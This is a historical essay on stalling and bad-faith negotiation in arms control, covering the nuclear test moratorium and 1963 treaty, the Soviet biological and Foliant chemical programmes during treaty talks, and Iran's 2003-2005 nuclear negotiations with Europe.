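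The Soviets were probably stalling before that. In May, McCloy reported Dean's view that they wanted to avoid both a treaty and the blame for breaking off the talks, and would prolong the talks until they could merge them with the disarmament negotiations. Khrushchev's explanation to Chen supports this reading. He said he had tied the two subjects together because a separate test ban would let the West put monitoring posts in the Soviet Union and gather intelligence. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961) records that in September he told the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that he negotiated with the Americans on disarmament so that people could see who was blocking it. This is a clear example of the propaganda that Iklé counted among the side effects of talks.

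The evidence does not support extending the charge of bad faith back to 1958. The Soviets made real concessions at the Conference of Experts, dropped the veto in 1959 and nearly reached a deal in 1960. Khrushchev told McCloy that he had once been ready to sign because he trusted the Americans more at the time. That account was convenient for him, but it fits the sequence of events better than a three-year deception does.

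The Soviet Union broke no agreement when it resumed testing, because Eisenhower had declared in 1959 that the United States was free to test. His statement gave the Soviet Union good reason to consider itself free too, but it did not excuse misleading people about Soviet plans. Time reported in September 1961 that Khrushchev had vowed for months not to resume testing unilaterally.

The Soviet government also complained that France, an American ally, had tested four bombs in the Sahara since 1960 while the Soviet Union refrained from testing. McCloy replied that the United States gave France no information about nuclear weapons and was on bad terms with it over the issue. French tests could still have helped the Western alliance, and they made it harder to argue that a ban among three powers would be enough. But the Soviets first raised the French tests at Geneva in March 1961, according to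 Ogle, and Khrushchev did not list them among his reasons when he told Chen about the decision. The tests therefore look more like a justification than the main cause.

The Berlin crisis mattered more. Khrushchev told McCloy that Western threats of war over the city had strengthened the case for testing, and the crisis was dangerous. But he also privately described the tests as a means of pressure, so they were not purely defensive. He may have been exaggerating to impress the Chinese, who favoured a harder line against the West.

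Soviet generals and weapons scientists probably did press Khrushchev to resume testing, and Burr and Montford count this pressure among the reasons for his decision. If the pressure became strong only in 1961, he could have been sincere until then. But when he told McCloy that he was resisting it, he had already given in.

Khrushchev's objection to inspection does not fully explain Soviet conduct either. On 3 September, Kennedy and Macmillan offered a ban on atmospheric tests without inspectors, under which each country would monitor the others with its own instruments. Khrushchev refused. In November, after the Soviet series had ended, his government proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, also without inspectors, and an open-ended moratorium on underground tests. This was the second time the Soviet Union had proposed to stop testing just after a large series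 of its own. The United States had done something similar in 1958, when Eisenhower chose a start date for its moratorium that left time for another American series first.

Kennedy was deceived, but his own officials had also prepared for tests while the talks continued, and had worried about how this would look. When he sent Dean back to Geneva in August 1961, he expected the Soviets to refuse and wanted the world to see that he had tried. He had not yet decided to test, though, and his negotiators were offering a treaty he was prepared to sign.

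### The 1963 treaty and its safeguards

After the moratorium, American officials were determined not to rely on another informal pause. Seaborg wrote to the secretary of state in October 1961 to oppose one, according to the Office of the Historian's *October 1961*, a State Department list of documents. In early 1962 Kennedy said that any treaty would need inspections to detect preparations for tests as well as the tests themselves, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*. Such inspections would have been hard to arrange. In the summer of 1961, McCloy had told Khrushchev that the Americans could show him their test sites, but McCloy doubted it would help, because the Soviets could say that preparations had begun the day after the visit.

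The Americans and British rejected a Soviet proposal of November 1961 for an uninspected moratorium on underground tests. On 2 March 1962, Kennedy then announced the coming atmospheric tests and ruled out another uninspected moratorium. In August the Americans and British offered Moscow a choice between a complete ban with inspections and a ban that left out underground tests and needed no inspectors, but the Soviets turned down both.

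By then, new research had shown that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than the Americans had thought, and the two sides had moved closer on inspections. At the end of 1962 Khrushchev accepted two or three inspections a year. He said Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that the United States would settle for two to four, which Dean denied. The official American position was eight to ten, though Kennedy privately authorised his negotiators to go down to five. The Soviets would not go above three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, which is a reason to refuse them even if it had no plans to cheat.

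Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, still asked for a complete ban when he arrived in Moscow in July 1963, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. But the American and Soviet governments disagreed about identifying underground explosions. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited (or Partial) Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and space but not underground. Each country could monitor the banned tests largely from outside the others' territory. A year earlier, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had pointed out that a ban on atmospheric tests would let the United States continue testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but underground tests became routine and both powers went on developing weapons.

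Kennedy also had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, whose opposition could have led the Senate to reject the treaty. They agreed to support it on conditions that covered further testing and better monitoring of other countries. One resulting commitment, Safeguard C, required the United States to stay ready to test where the treaty banned testing. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

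The United States adopted Safeguard C because it had found its facilities dismantled and its specialists scattered in 1961. The AEC official who led the programme suggested that Ogle write his history as background for anyone who might have to carry out the programme. When the history appeared in 1985, the United States was still testing underground, but Foster warned in the foreword that this maintained only a small fraction of what a return to atmospheric testing would require.

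## Secret programmes during the biological and chemical weapons talks

Other countries can detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere from far away, but not work on biological and chemical weapons. From outside, a laboratory that breeds a more dangerous germ can look like one that makes vaccines, and a chemical weapons plant can look like a pesticide factory. Governments still negotiated bans on both kinds of weapon, and the Soviet Union ran large secret programmes during both sets of talks. The biological ban took less than three years to agree and had no inspectors. It took another twenty years to agree the chemical ban, which had many inspectors.

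### A ban without inspectors

Until the late 1960s, diplomats in Geneva discussed biological and chemical weapons together. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union insisted on covering both kinds until 1971, and the two superpowers then settled the final text between them. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), they dropped on-site verification and a ban on research, both of which were in the British draft. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote the fullest history of the Soviet programme in 2012, drawing on interviews with people who had worked in it.

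The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors throughout the test ban talks. The United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons whatever other countries did, partly because it saw little military use for them, so it had less reason to insist on inspectors than it had in the nuclear test talks. It lost little by accepting a treaty without inspectors, and demanding them might have prevented any treaty.

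The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. Work on vaccines and other defences remained legal, so a laboratory could use much the same equipment to comply with the treaty or to break it. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

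### What Moscow decided before it signed

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928. By the late 1960s some officials in the defence ministry thought it had achieved little and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces its revival largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. Ovchinnikov wanted Soviet biology to catch up with Western genetic engineering and saw that the military was the most likely source of money. He supposedly said that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, became Ovchinnikov's main ally.

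Leitenberg dates the decision to expand the programme to the end of 1971, about four months before the Soviet Union signed the Convention. Zilinskas places it between 1969 and 1971. In 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that concealed weapons research. Together with the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, it ran 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven or eight were plants that could begin mass-producing weapons if the leadership expected a major war.

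If these dates are right, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that its leaders had already decided to break. But the papers recording the decision are still secret. Most of the testimony comes from Biopreparat scientists, and even the managers among them were not cleared to know what the leadership had discussed. Leitenberg himself refers to a 1972 decision in his lecture slides, *A History of the Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons Program* (2019), and if the decision came a few months later, it could have followed the signing.

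Even then, the case for bad faith would be strong. The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme in April 1972 and would have had to close it to comply. Instead, it greatly expanded the programme, mostly after the signing, through decrees in 1973, 1981 and 1985. The current director of Ovchinnikov's old institute describes those decrees as measures for "biosecurity", in keeping with the official Russian position that the work was defensive.

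It is harder to say who in Moscow knew that the Soviet Union had signed in bad faith. The programme was more secret than the nuclear one, and very few civilian officials had access to it, so the Soviet diplomats in Geneva may not have known about it. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, left most military decisions to the defence ministry. According to one account, he told the Politburo in 1971 that communists must "string along with the capitalists for a while" as their military programmes continued. Zilinskas thinks an expanded biological programme would have suited that strategy, but Brezhnev did not mention biological weapons in the quoted remark.

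The Soviet Union does not seem to have been stalling. It agreed to the treaty soon after accepting the idea of one. It had little reason to wait, because the treaty provided for no inspections and it could sign while continuing its secret programme.

### Soviet suspicion of a hidden American programme

Many people in the Soviet programme believed the Americans were cheating too. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit had been superficial. At compulsory briefings, the KGB, the Soviet security service, told Biopreparat scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some scientists found this a crude appeal to patriotism.

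American agencies had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the biological weapons programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year.

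Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their history that this deception might have caused a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, as reported in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision to violate the Convention. He also noted that the deception does not appear in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. Those papers are weak evidence, though, because they were written at least fifteen years after the decision was made in 1971.

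Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the Americans had stopped, while lower-ranking officers and scientists could have believed otherwise. If Soviet officials sincerely suspected that the American programme continued, that might explain why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons, but not why it promised to give them up.

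### Sverdlovsk, a defector and the cover story

In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive, an American research institute that publishes declassified documents. A military biological facility stood just upwind. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the American and Soviet governments argued about the cause throughout the 1980s. The Soviet Union could keep giving this explanation because the Biological Weapons Convention gave other states no right to send inspectors.

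Western intelligence agencies had gathered a good deal of evidence by the mid-1980s, but their governments did not confront Moscow until after Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989. Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, described a vast programme.

Kremlin papers published with *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show how Soviet officials responded. In December 1989 they decided to keep saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that the outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict years of denials. The next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew the passage, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and two party officials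 complained that he had had no right to disclose the subject to the draft's recipients.

The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a selective account of the programme. In late July officials met in Zaikov's office to draft what the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, would tell his American counterpart, James Baker. The final text included "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze alluded to the episode in his memoirs and remarked that lying was "always unproductive".

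American and British officials raised the programme with Gorbachev or Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg says the documents prove that Gorbachev knew about it while denying that it existed. Hoffman is more cautious about what Gorbachev knew before Zaikov's letter, and notes that Soviet officials lied to each other and to Gorbachev. But by mid-May 1990 he had been told enough to know that a flat denial was false.

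The papers also suggest that the Soviet government found the programme hard to end once it had begun lying about it, because admitting the truth would have exposed its earlier denials. The Politburo had discussed the subject since November 1986, under the name "Special Problems". It considered destroying the stockpiles but keeping the rest of the programme, and destruction apparently began only in late 1989.

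### How the inspections of the 1990s stalled

Under Western pressure, Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat. The three governments first spent months negotiating how many sites the experts could see, for how long and under what conditions. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part in every visit, wrote in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that these talks gave the Soviet side time to clean up the sites and prepare cover stories.

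The experts toured four institutes in January 1991. At one, officials kept them out of some laboratories on the pretext of quarantine. At another, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. When a Soviet team toured four American sites that December, it saw derelict equipment from before 1969 and claimed that the United States had kept a mothballed capability.

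In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted under American pressure that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until that March. He promised to close it and dismiss the officers in charge. Leitenberg says Yeltsin did neither and seems to have assumed a decree would be enough. Later that year, more defectors reported that the work was continuing.

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain issued a joint statement, often called the Trilateral Agreement. According to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Russia said it had ended offensive research and halved the staff of its military biological programmes. It agreed to visits to non-military sites at any time. Visits to military sites were to follow on a reciprocal basis. In another document posted by FAS, a State Department spokesman said these would involve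 "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel".

American and British teams visited four Russian sites, the most they were allowed, in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of them they found signs of banned work after 1975. They also argued with their hosts about where each site ended, since the Russians offered to open neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up another site.

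The Russians had insisted on return visits. In February 1994 they inspected two American plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which let them in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Russia also suspected a British company in Liverpool of making anthrax, but it turned out to have packaged vaccine for British troops.

The governments then turned to rules for visiting military laboratories. The Russian negotiators wanted visits limited to two days, with narrow site boundaries and objectives that both sides had agreed beforehand. The United States and Britain gave confidential accounts of their own past weapons programmes. Russia gave its account in October 1994 and disclosed much less than the American and British governments had expected. In their September 1992 statement, the governments had planned a series of working groups on different subjects, but a British minister later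 told the UK Parliament that only one had been set up, and that it had met twice. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state about the process and received no reply.

Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators, who he says "ran these negotiations into the ground". Kelly also thinks Russia's refusal to account for its past or open its military sites contributed greatly to the failure, but he adds that all three governments lacked the resolve to continue. The Americans and British had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed. David Franz, an American who took part in the visits, told the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011) that the West had tried to force the Russians to confess when it should have worked with them on a common problem.

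The Russian defence ministry was probably stalling. Each argument about procedure helped it keep its three laboratories closed, and they were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. However, reciprocity is normal in arms inspections, and an unanswered letter suggests that the West was not very determined. The delay also does not prove that the laboratories were still developing weapons. They may have been hiding only work done before 1992, much of which would have embarrassed officers still in their posts. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the position "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" but allow that it could be better than people fear.

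### The attempt to add inspections

While the three governments argued over site visits, the members of the Convention were considering how to verify compliance in every member country. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts identified 21 possible measures in its *Report* (1993). From 1995 to 2001, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have added legally binding checks to the Convention. Under their mandate, the measures were to be reliable but also "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025).

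In the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention* (1998), Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin urged the negotiators to finish "at the earliest possible date". Two years earlier, their governments had let the trilateral visits lapse. Supporting the protocol may have been a sincere attempt to find an alternative to the visits, but it also did not commit Russia to anything while its military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. Kelly doubted that the checks proposed up to then could ever have shown whether Russia had given up biological weapons.

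In July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol, saying the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". Drug companies had also turned against inspections. Kelly traces part of their opposition to the Russian visits to Pfizer, so the reciprocity Russia had demanded in the trilateral talks helped defeat the protocol.

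The members met again that winter to review the Convention. Less than two hours before the conference was due to close, the American delegation proposed annual meetings on condition that the other members end the protocol negotiators' mandate. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that many delegates thought this was a deliberate attempt to wreck the conference. The delegates adjourned it for almost a year. By September 2002 the United States opposed even the annual meetings it had proposed.

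The United States was not stalling, though it may have treated the other members roughly. It rejected the protocol openly and accepted the blame, and Kelly, a committed supporter of verification, had similar doubts about whether inspections would work. It also had secrets to protect. The New York Times reported in September 2001 that American research on defences against biological weapons was testing the limits of the Convention. Diplomats told Rissanen that the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations to other members. Those declarations were meant to build trust, so the omission gave Russia and others some reason to be suspicious.

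Talks on verification did not properly resume until 2022, when a conference of the members set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. The group first met in March 2023, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Compliance and verification is one of the group's seven topics. It is also designing two permanent bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to promote international cooperation.

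At the end of the ninth session in August 2026, 93.5 percent of the draft text was marked green (agreed) or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Much of the agreed text on verification only lists what later discussions might cover, so even agreement on the whole text would not bring inspectors. The group had five working days left. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, said that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

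Another meeting of the group opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN secretary-general António Guterres told the meeting by video that the Convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### Foliant and the long chemical talks

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. The United States stopped producing them in 1969 but kept its stockpile. In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev promised a joint initiative on chemical disarmament, and their governments held bilateral talks from 1976 to 1980. Leitenberg says in his slides that the Soviet Union refused any verification throughout.

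In May 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a secret programme, code-named Foliant, to develop a new generation of nerve agents, some of which later became known as Novichok. The programme began at about the same time as the biological one, but no treaty banned this work, and the Soviet Union had not promised to stop it. Secrecy alone does not show bad faith, since most governments conceal weapons research.

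A second secret decree, in March 1983, is much more incriminating. It ordered the main chemical weapons institute to develop binary versions of the new agents. A binary weapon contains two less dangerous ingredients that combine only when someone uses it. The programme's stated purpose was to catch up with the United States, which was developing three binary weapons. But Leitenberg writes that the Soviet Union also wanted ingredients that resembled ordinary industrial chemicals, to evade inspections under a future treaty.

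If that is right, the Soviet Union was designing weapons to escape a ban while it was negotiating the ban's terms. This would be stronger evidence of bad faith than the existence of Foliant. Leitenberg's slides summarise the decree without quoting it, so it is unclear whether the decree itself mentioned evasion. Vil Mirzayanov, who worked at the institute, supports the charge. Arab News quotes his memoirs as saying that he and hundreds of other scientists had taken part in "a conspiracy against the future convention on chemical weapons".

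### The American demand for inspections anywhere

In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would have let inspectors visit government sites at short notice, with no right for the host country to refuse. The Soviet Union objected, as some in Washington had expected. Critics suspected that American officials who opposed a treaty supported the inspection demand because they thought Moscow would never accept it.

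Both the suspicion and the demand for inspections were reasonable. The Soviet Union had refused verification in the previous talks, and a weaker treaty would have repeated the main defect of the Biological Weapons Convention. Such inspections might have uncovered a programme like Foliant, which the Americans did not know about. Officials who wanted no treaty could therefore support the same proposal as those who wanted a strong one.

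The United States was also preparing to make chemical weapons again. The Reagan administration argued that new binary weapons would give Moscow a reason to negotiate. Gorbachev announced in April 1987 that the Soviet Union was ending its own production, and American production began that December. Russia has since drawn this contrast in a statement published by the OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty. The talks did not hide the American programme, which Congress had debated publicly for years, though a Soviet official could well have thought the Americans were using them as cover for rearmament.

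In August 1987 Shevardnadze told the Geneva conference that the Soviet Union would accept mandatory inspections at short notice. Anyone who had supported the American demand for them hoping the Soviets would refuse now faced possible Soviet inspections of American sites. The United States and some of its allies grew more worried about protecting their own secrets. The final treaty kept the inspections but let the host country shield sensitive equipment and documents, an arrangement known as managed access.

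The Soviet reversal was probably sincere about the known stockpile. In October 1987 the Soviet Union showed foreign observers around parts of Shikhany, its main chemical weapons testing ground. In September 1989 it agreed to exchange data on stockpiles with the United States. In June 1990 the two governments agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. Leitenberg thinks none of this would have happened without Gorbachev. But neither government ratified either agreement, and they carried out both only in part.

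The Soviet Union continued to protect its Foliant programme. At Shikhany it displayed only older weapons. It had built a pilot plant for the new agents in Uzbekistan in 1986, and in April 1991 Gorbachev secretly awarded the Lenin Prize to the programme's leaders. Several generals opposed destroying chemical weapons even in principle. Yeltsin later put one of them, the prizewinner Anatoly Kuntsevich, in charge of the commission for carrying out the biological and chemical treaties. Gorbachev may have accepted inspections because he wanted disarmament, and the generals may have gone along because they expected to keep the weapons they valued most.

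The United States made a large concession in May 1991. President Bush said it would give up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, provided that the Soviet Union joined, according to Leitenberg (2019). Negotiators finished the text in September 1992, governments signed it in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997.

### What Mirzayanov revealed

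Mirzayanov's job at the institute had included checking for leaks of dangerous chemicals. In September 1991 and again a year later, he published articles in the Russian press about continuing work on chemical weapons. Days after Russia joined other countries in presenting the finished treaty to the United Nations, the Baltimore Sun reported on 18 October 1992 that scientists in Moscow were still doing research under Foliant (reproduced in Lowry 2018, *Novichuk*). The Russian authorities arrested Mirzayanov that month.

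By the end of 1991, negotiators had agreed on the treaty's lists of chemicals that states had to declare and inspectors had to monitor. According to Leitenberg, they first received information about the new agents in October 1992 and never discussed reopening the text. They had reason to fear that a dispute about the lists might undo the whole agreement. But leaving the text unchanged meant that a state could keep a weapon off the lists by hiding it until the talks had ended.

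In private talks with the United States in 1994, Russia admitted developing the agents but described the work as legitimate. It did not declare them when it joined the treaty. After the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the Russian ambassador to the OPCW denied that Moscow had ever worked on such a poison. Proekt (2018), a Russian investigative outlet, responded with documents describing the Soviet programme. The documents and the 1994 admission both confirm that the Soviet Union developed the poison, but they do not establish whether Russia used it in Salisbury.

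Mirzayanov criticised the treaty at first but later urged the US Senate to ratify it. He had seen the Russian programme from the inside and now thought the treaty was the best way to tackle covert programmes, according to a letter published by FAS.

### What each treaty allowed states to hide

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union could hide a whole industry, including laboratories, factories and stocks of weapons. It did not have to accept inspectors, and the declarations that members later began to exchange were not legally binding. Other states learned the most from an accident, intelligence reports and defectors. Those sources raised suspicion in 1979, but an admission came more than a decade later.

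The Chemical Weapons Convention made large stocks and factories much harder to conceal. Russia declared almost 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and 24 production sites, and the United States declared about 31,000 tonnes of agents. In September 2017 Russia announced that it had finished destroying its declared weapons. Such declarations can be false, but inspectors can check them against what they find at the sites.

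The treaty still did not require states to declare weapons they had buried before a cutoff in the 1970s or dumped at sea before 1985, and states could destroy others unobserved until it took effect. Leitenberg cites reports that Gorbachev ordered officials to bury or dump large quantities in 1987 to bring the Soviet total closer to the American one. Western intelligence agencies had once estimated Soviet stocks at 300,000 to 400,000 tonnes. The difference between those estimates and the declared total could reflect secret disposal, Western exaggeration or both.

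The treaty also bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the lists. The new agents were therefore illegal from the start, but routine inspectors had no particular reason to look for them. The chemical treaty reduced what a state could gain by signing in bad faith, because the state would probably have to give up most of its arsenal and rely on what it could hide in a few laboratories.

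The members added the Novichok agents to the lists in November 2019, as described in UNIDIR's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022). The Soviet leadership had approved Foliant 48 years earlier.

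## Talks as protection from sanctions and attack: Iran and North Korea

The Soviet Union was too powerful for other states to punish much while it negotiated. A weaker state may face sanctions or bombing, which gives it another reason to keep talking. Other governments usually hold back during talks, because punishing a state that is still negotiating looks unreasonable and could prevent a deal. Meanwhile, the state can continue any work that the talks do not cover. In the earlier model, such a state loses a lot by leaving openly (S is large), so it may stay in talks that it expects to fail.

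### What Iran suspended in 2003

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, then found that Iran had hidden much of its work on uranium enrichment. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power station fuel can also enrich it further for use in a bomb. In September 2003 the agency's board demanded a full account. The board could also refer Iran to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

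Hassan Rouhani, a senior cleric and security official, took charge of the negotiations. In *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*, a speech to Iranian officials, Rouhani (2005) recalled that the leadership had expected a referral that November even if Iran cooperated fully. The leadership thought Iran was not ready for a referral, so it turned to Europe for help. On 21 October 2003 the British, French and German foreign ministers came to Tehran. Iran agreed to disclose its past work, accept wider inspections and suspend enrichment. In return, by Rouhani's account, the Europeans promised to resist American pressure for a referral, and in November they did.

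The Tehran agreement left the IAEA to define enrichment. Jenkins, who was Britain's ambassador to the agency at the time, writes in *Did Hassan Rouhani Dupe Europe in 2003?* that the Europeans hoped the definition would cover a plant at Isfahan. The plant was meant to turn yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), the gas fed into centrifuges. But the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, chose a narrower definition, which covered installing and running centrifuges but not making them or the gas. Iran could therefore finish the Isfahan plant without breaking the agreement, and Jenkins concludes that Iran did not deceive anyone.

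That seems right about the construction work, but less so about what followed. On 10 November 2003 Iran told the agency that it had decided "not to produce feed material for enrichment processes", according to an IAEA report a year later. In April 2004 Iran announced that it would test the production line for UF6, which is a feed material for enrichment. When the agency objected, Iran replied that it had never undertaken not to produce feed material.

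The two sides also quarrelled over centrifuge parts. In February 2004 Iran agreed to stop making them, and the Europeans promised to work to have the Iranian case handled more routinely at the board's June meeting. Three private Iranian companies kept making the parts because of contract disputes, and in June the board criticised Iran instead of easing the pressure. Iran then resumed the work. By October it had assembled 135 new rotors, the spinning parts of centrifuges, and had not let inspectors seal them.

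The Paris Agreement of November 2004 closed these gaps. Iran suspended centrifuge manufacturing and all tests and production at conversion plants for as long as negotiations on a long-term deal continued. The text circulated by the IAEA (2004) calls the suspension voluntary and "not a legal obligation".

Iran tested the limits of this agreement too. *IAEA Board Welcomes EU-Iran Agreement* (Crail and Lorenzo Sobrado) cites reports that it rushed to convert 22 tons of uranium into UF6 before the suspension began. The reports probably confused the yellowcake fed into the plant with the UF6 gas that came out. According to *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* (2004), Iran made 3.5 tonnes of UF6 between the board's September meeting and the start of the suspension. Iran also asked to keep 20 sets of centrifuge components for research, then dropped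 the request after a weekend of negotiations.

### Rouhani's account of the gain

Rouhani gave his speech to President Mohammad Khatami and the Supreme Cultural Revolution Council, which sets policy on education and research. He said Iran had agreed to suspend work only in areas where it had no technical problems. Iran had been installing equipment at Isfahan during the talks in Tehran, and he said that "by creating a calm environment, we were able to complete the work in Esfahan", as translated in The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words*. He also argued that a few more months of talks, even fruitless ones, could delay Security Council action by a year. Iran could use that time to work on the technology, settle its legal problems with the IAEA and prepare the public.

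The Iran Primer dates the speech to mid-2005, while Kane (2006), in *Nuclear Decision-Making in Iran*, dates it to October or November 2004. Kane's date is more likely, because Rouhani ended by telling his listeners it was time to break their fast, and Ramadan fell in October and November in 2004. An Iranian journal published the speech on 30 September 2005, before that year's Ramadan began. So Rouhani was probably speaking just before the Paris Agreement, while the Isfahan plant was still running.

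Rouhani's audience included people who thought Iran had conceded too much, so he had a reason to make the talks sound more cunning than they were. The Washington Times (2006) wrote in its report on the speech that Iran had "duped" the Europeans, but that was the newspaper's word. Rouhani told the council that Iran had not lied but had sometimes disclosed information late. He said a political agreement that let Iran make its own nuclear fuel would be "very desirable" and that there was a chance of one. He also said Iran's leaders had decided on the October 2003 concessions beforehand and would have made them even without a deal.

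Another negotiator, Hossein Mousavian, was also answering critics at home when he described the gain in much the same way on Iranian television in August 2005. In a translation by MEMRI, an American organisation that monitors Middle Eastern media, he said that "thanks to the negotiations with Europe we gained another year". Without that year, he thought, Iran would have had to leave Isfahan unfinished or face the Security Council.

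Kane takes Rouhani's speech as support for the view that Iran negotiated mainly to gain time. The speech is strong evidence that delay was one of Iran's aims, because Rouhani explained the value of further delay while the talks were still going on. But he could also have wanted a deal that allowed enrichment, which the Europeans were not offering. Iran's stalling on the terms available therefore does not show that it would have rejected every agreement.

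### Were the Europeans stalling too?

Iran did give something up when it stopped running centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment site, where inspectors checked the seals and camera records every month. It first announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power stations. The Europeans had therefore delayed enrichment for more than two years, although Iran used part of that time to finish the plant that would supply material for enrichment.

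On 23 March 2005 Iran proposed terms for resuming enrichment. It offered to enrich uranium only to a low level, keep inspectors permanently at its plants, and immediately turn the enriched uranium into fuel rods, which would make it much harder to use in weapons. Jenkins recalled that "all of us were impressed by the proposal", according to Common Dreams' *US Rejected 2005 Iranian Offer Ensuring No Nuclear Weapons* (2012), which draws on Mousavian's memoirs and an interview with Jenkins. The Europeans asked for more time to consider it but did not explore it further.

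Jenkins said he had known "in my heart of hearts" that the proposal was a waste of time, because the British government would not accept any enrichment. It refused to allow even 20 centrifuges for research, since Britain had mastered the technology with fewer. Mousavian writes that the French ambassador told him in April that enrichment in Iran was an American red line which the Europeans could not cross. Mousavian then suggested a plan under which Iran would start with about 3,000 centrifuges and export all their output. The Iranian leadership accepted it on condition that the Europeans agreed before Iran's presidential election in June, but the Europeans did not agree in time.

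In a note published as the IAEA's *Communication dated 1 August 2005 received from the Permanent Mission* (2005), Iran accused the Europeans of dragging out the talks. It said they wanted to keep the suspension in place until the end of enrichment became "a fait accompli". It also complained that they had still not presented a full proposal nearly nine months after the Paris Agreement.

This charge has some merit. The Europeans gained from every month of suspension, and at least one of their diplomats knew that the Iranian offer could not succeed. But they seem to have wanted an agreement in which Iran gave up enrichment in return for trade, technology and security guarantees. Jenkins said they had hoped that Iran's refusal was only an opening position and that incentives and the threat of referral would change its mind. That makes them hard bargainers who misjudged the other side, though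 the mistake did them little harm while it lasted. They also had reason to be cautious about the offer, because if Iran had later expelled the inspectors, 3,000 centrifuges could have made enough material for a bomb in roughly a year.

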